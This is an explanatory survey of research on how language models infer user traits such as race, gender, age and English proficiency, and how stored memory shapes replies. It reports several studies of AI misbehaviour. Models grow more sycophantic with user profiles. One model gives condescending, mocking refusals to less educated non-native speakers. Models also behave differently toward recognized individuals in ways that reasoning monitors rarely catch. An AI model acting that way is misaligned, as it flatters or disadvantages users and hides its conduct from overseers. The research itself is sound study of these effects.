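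A model's reply can depend on the user for several reasons. The user may have asked for a certain kind of reply, as when a tenant tells the model to avoid legal terms. The software may have stored a fact, such as the city where the tenant lives, and supplied it to the model. Or the model may have inferred something it wasn't told, such as that a tenant who uses an unusual turn of phrase is an immigrant. Users know what they have asked for and can sometimes look up what the software has stored, but they normally can't see what the model has inferred, so they can't correct it.

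### Stereotyped tastes and stated identities

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied inferences from stereotypes in three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each of 14,000 conversations built from templates, a simulated user says hello, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and then asks for advice in six more rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items are neutral in some conversations, such as bread or watching movies, while in others they all fit a stereotype of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

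The researchers trained linear probes to read the models' beliefs, using only the introductions and adding a category for those that revealed nothing. Miso soup never appeared in the training data, so the probes couldn't have learned to treat the words as a label, which was Garg's concern about earlier probes.

When users did not state their race but had stereotypically Asian tastes, Gemma's probe classified them as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent when their tastes were neutral. Llama's probe classified users as Asian in 24.6 per cent of the stereotyped conversations by the end, and in none of the neutral ones.

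Some of these readings may be noise. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" for no apparent reason, and Gemma's other probes became more erratic as the conversations went on. A model's activations may also connect miso soup with Asia without connecting either to the user.

The models' answers are better evidence, and they changed less. When the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time. The stereotypes were more apparent in responses to indirect requests, at least for some groups. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, the user asked Llama for a story about themselves at a festival "from my culture", and Llama included Korean street food and K-pop.

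Stating one's identity at the start of a conversation helps, but models don't always retain it. All three models largely did when the later topics were neutral. When the topics were stereotypical of a different group, Gemma's probes often indicated that group instead. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probes indicated the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 per cent of conversations and the stated group in 24 to 39 per cent. Llama's errors were mainly on gender, where its probe indicated a different gender from the one stated up to 38.6 per cent of the time.

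Only Gemma's answers consistently moved towards the stereotype, and only for gender. The share of its indirect answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender instead of the stated one rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points, depending on the genders involved. So a man who states his gender and then talks about designing clothes is more likely to get an answer written for a woman from Gemma.

Steering the models towards the identity that the user had stated mostly fixed this. When the user hadn't stated one, steering towards "no information" made the models' indirect answers mention the stereotyped group even more often. It seems to be easier to make a model use a fact the user has stated than to stop it from inferring one.

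### What real conversations reveal

Real users rarely fit a stereotype six times in a row. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Kimi K2.6, a large open model, could guess the traits of people in PRISM, the collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table gives micro-averaged F1 scores, which equal the percentage of correct guesses when a model makes one guess per user. It also gives the scores for guessing at random and for always guessing the most common label. The traits on which Kimi did best compared with always guessing the most common label come first.

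| Trait | Random guessing | Most common label | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command of English | 50.0 | 58.9 | 70.4 |
| Gender | 33.3 | 49.8 | 58.6 |
| Marital status | 25.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| Religion | 25.0 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Age | 33.3 | 52.8 | 50.5 |
| Ethnicity | 25.0 | 73.2 | 68.4 |
| Education | 33.3 | 59.7 | 33.0 |

Gender and command of English were the only traits Kimi guessed more accurately than it would have by always choosing the most common label. On education, it did no better than chance. It guessed "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

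The test may understate what a strong model can do. The researchers turned off extended reasoning to reduce computing costs. Kimi also refused to guess for 530 conversations, mostly on controversial topics, where people may reveal more about themselves. Zaman and Garimella got better results for gender from full ChatGPT histories, which contain far more text than a single PRISM conversation.

Even a model that can't name a user's group might treat groups differently. To check, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of real conversations and compared the advice that three smaller models gave different groups. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other four areas, the gap never exceeded 4.9 percentage points.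 Advice varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points in the other areas.

### Topic as a proxy

Since users' groups explain so little of that variation, the researchers used regression to predict the advice from users' traits and many features of the conversation, including its topic, emotional tone, politeness and readability. Topic was generally the best predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or looking for a job. Some of the links are hard to explain. For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor.

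The researchers also compared topic and group directly. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 recommended to two PRISM users:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Discussing different topics adds about $180 to the difference between two people's recommendations, while belonging to different groups adds between $3 and $14. But two people from the same group who discussed the same topic still got recommendations almost $1,500 apart, so these topic labels leave most of the variation unexplained. That may be because PRISM has only 22 broad topics. The study's second dataset has 560 specific opening prompts, and in that dataset the regression accounted for 77.5 per cent of the variation in Llama's salary advice, with topic as the strongest predictor.

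Differences between groups can arise because the groups talk about different topics. Younger PRISM users discussed job searches more, conversations about job searches led to lower recommended salaries, and younger users got slightly lower recommendations on average. This can happen without the model using any information about age. However, adding topic to the regressions reduced the small influence of users' traits by only about 14 per cent, so most of that influence must have some other source.

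These results also don't rule out that the models infer things about the user. Neither dataset records income, so a model could treat a user's interest in luxury travel as a sign of wealth and recommend a higher salary for that reason. That inference would be unjustified in the second dataset, because the organizers supplied the opening prompt in most of the conversations.

The researchers told the models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics, but this helped only with the political questions. Perhaps the models didn't follow the instruction. The instruction would also have little effect if the models were reacting to the topic and not to anything they had inferred about the user.

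### Why invented users are easier to read

The results from templates and from real conversations look contradictory partly because the researchers scored them differently. The users in the template conversations are invented, including the one who likes miso soup, so a probe's guess counts as right when it agrees with the stereotype. In PRISM, a guess counts as right when it agrees with what people reported about themselves. A model that always guessed the stereotype would get a perfect score on the templates but do badly on real people who don't fit it.

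Real cues are also weaker and scarcer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women are 1.2 times as likely as men to bring up a certain topic, and that half of all users are women. Someone who brings it up is then a woman with probability

1.2 / (1.2 + 1) = 0.55

which is hardly better than a coin toss. Six unrelated topics of this kind would raise the odds to 1.2⁶, or about three to one. But if a model has absorbed an exaggerated stereotype and acts as if the ratio were four, the same six topics would give odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to one. The template conversations supply six such cues and count the exaggerated conclusion as correct. A PRISM conversation may supply only one, and the exaggeration makes the model's guesses worse.

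The task is even easier when language models write the conversations, as they did for Chen and colleagues' dashboard. A model that makes up an "older user" will probably draw on much the same stereotypes as the model that reads the conversation.

Bad guesses can still do harm. A model that assumes nearly every user is a young man and a native English speaker will score close to the baseline on PRISM and misjudge most of the women and older people who use it. The F1 scores compare Kimi's guesses with users' actual traits, so they don't measure what a model assumes when it gives advice.

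### Apparent education and command of English

Poole-Dayan and colleagues described the user to the models, which left the models much less to infer. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions, with and without a biography that conveyed the user's education, English proficiency or country. All three models were less accurate on the misconception questions when the user had little education or was not a native speaker. On the science questions, the drop was clearest for Claude, while GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for less educated users who were also not native speakers.

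Claude refused to answer almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused such users no more often than usual. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.7 per cent of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Country alone had a less consistent effect. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians but better for Chinese people than without a biography.

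They suggest that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that models could learn from this to give uneducated users worse answers. But this could happen only if the raters' own messages revealed how much they knew. Otherwise the model would learn to give worse answers to everyone.

The three models are now old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the generated biographies were caricatures. People also don't normally begin a science question with a paragraph about their schooling. But a memory feature can put something like a biography before every question, so the researchers consider their result relevant to ordinary use.

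More recent work varies only the wording of the request. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. The researchers rated skill from 1 to 4 on dimensions such as content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Each extra point on a dimension raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 for a tenfold increase in model size. Requests with weak vocabulary or organization tended to get replies with the same weakness, but the models didn't copy spelling mistakes.

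This gap may have little to do with what the models infer about the writer. At the lowest content level, the translator's instructions called for vague or off-topic ideas, and the judge then assessed each reply using a good translation that the model had never received. Anyone would answer a vague request less well, whoever sent it. People with limited English are still at a disadvantage, and removing every stereotype from the model would not change that.

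A model can also adapt too little. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) examines replies to questions that mix two languages. It reports that one model, EXAONE, used the question's main language slightly more often when that was the user's first language. But EXAONE and Qwen each replied to users in nearly the same mix of languages whether they had limited, working or native command of their second language. Someone who struggles with English may therefore get no more help in their own language than a fluent speaker does.

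### What assistants store

When a chat model has a memory feature, a remark in one conversation can affect replies months later. ChatGPT's memory keeps information about the user across conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's web search history and that Meta's AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram.

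Coding tools store facts about their users too. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that a 2026 version of Anthropic's Claude Code gave the model the e-mail address of the user's account. Anthropic also documents a memory system in which the tool accumulates facts about the user, some of them in text files that the user can open and correct.

It is harder to find out how consumer chatbots use what they store. Jain and colleagues could not test commercial memory features because companies don't offer them through the interfaces that researchers use. They recommend that chatbots display the stored profile, show which details affected a reply, and let users turn personalization down. These measures would help with stored facts but not with new inferences. A user who deleted "has two children" from a profile could not stop the model from working it out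 again from a question about school holidays.

### Memory and agreement

Jain and colleagues built their own version of memory to test whether it makes models more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from r/AmITheAsshole posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

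The models answered each dilemma with no context, with a student's conversation history, or with a short profile distilled from that history. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context, followed by the estimated change in percentage points:

| Model | No context | With history | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
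| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles had by far the largest effect on Claude, GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, but they came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and the conversation history did not. Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording its instructions, without deleting anything from memory.

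Other results also suggest that the models' beliefs about the students had little to do with the increase. Students' ratings of how well Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini had described their personalities did not predict sycophancy, and their gender and politics didn't either. ChatGPT-generated conversations unrelated to the students raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that Jain thinks the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

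Llama's figures are the least reliable because the researchers had to leave out the gibberish it produced with 38 per cent of the students' histories and 55 per cent of the unrelated conversations. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, shows that context doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic, although it still sided with the user in 41 per cent of replies without context.

The study found a closer link to the user model on politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history. The students then rated, on a four-point scale, how close each explanation came to their own views. On average, adding the history made no significant difference to the ratings. But the models could describe some students' politics much more accurately than others', and each step up on a five-step accuracy scale went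 with a higher rating for the explanation with history, by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

Some of this apparent mirroring could be coincidence. Perhaps the models were best at describing students who already agreed with them. Those students would have rated the explanations highly even if the models hadn't seen their history. Jain and colleagues' regression adjusts for this only by controlling for whether a student was liberal, so its estimates may be too high.

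### Users the model has heard of

A stored name can change a model's behavior if the model recognizes it. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities through the e-mail address, folder name and memory file that Claude Code supplies. They measured behavior that shouldn't depend on who is asking, such as how highly the models graded another assistant's answer.

Claude treated famous people in AI slightly differently from ordinary members of the public. With them, it was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would in an ethical dilemma, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. The differences were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident that it would follow through and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline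 requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

The researchers also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies, and reported confidence was lower with Askell on 22 of them. The user's identity appeared in less than 3 per cent of the written reasoning from the latest GPT and Claude models, so a developer monitoring the reasoning would rarely notice the effect.

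The software in these experiments stores little more than a name and an employer. The name presumably matters because of what the model learned about that person in training, which a user would not find in the memory file.

### Whether an informed user would approve

Choi and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that personalization is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Manipulation fails this test by definition, but careless stereotyping can also fail it, even when it doesn't exploit a user's weakness.

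The rule gives sensible answers in most of these cases. The person who asked about the dollar would presumably be happy that the model took the Eiffel Tower into account. The user from the small village would be unlikely to endorse a refusal based on where they live. A job seeker would object to a lower salary recommendation made only because they had mentioned their job search. The rule covers this last case even if the model inferred nothing about the job seeker, because it applies to the model's behavior rather than its beliefs.

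The rule's implications are much less clear when the user is a child. Suppose an assistant guesses from a girl's homework questions that she is 15, and refuses to plan a strict diet that it would plan for an adult. If being fully informed means knowing about the guess and the refusal, she would probably object. If it also means understanding what strict dieting can do to someone her age, she might agree. But then the developer is asking what a wiser version of her would say, rather than what she would say, and has to supply the answer itself.

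A 30-year-old woman retaking her school exams might send the same homework questions and get the same refusal. She could support a cautious rule for teenagers and still resent having it applied to her, and the test doesn't specify whether she should judge the rule or her own case. The assistant could let her prove her age, but she would have to share more personal information to correct a guess she never asked it to make.
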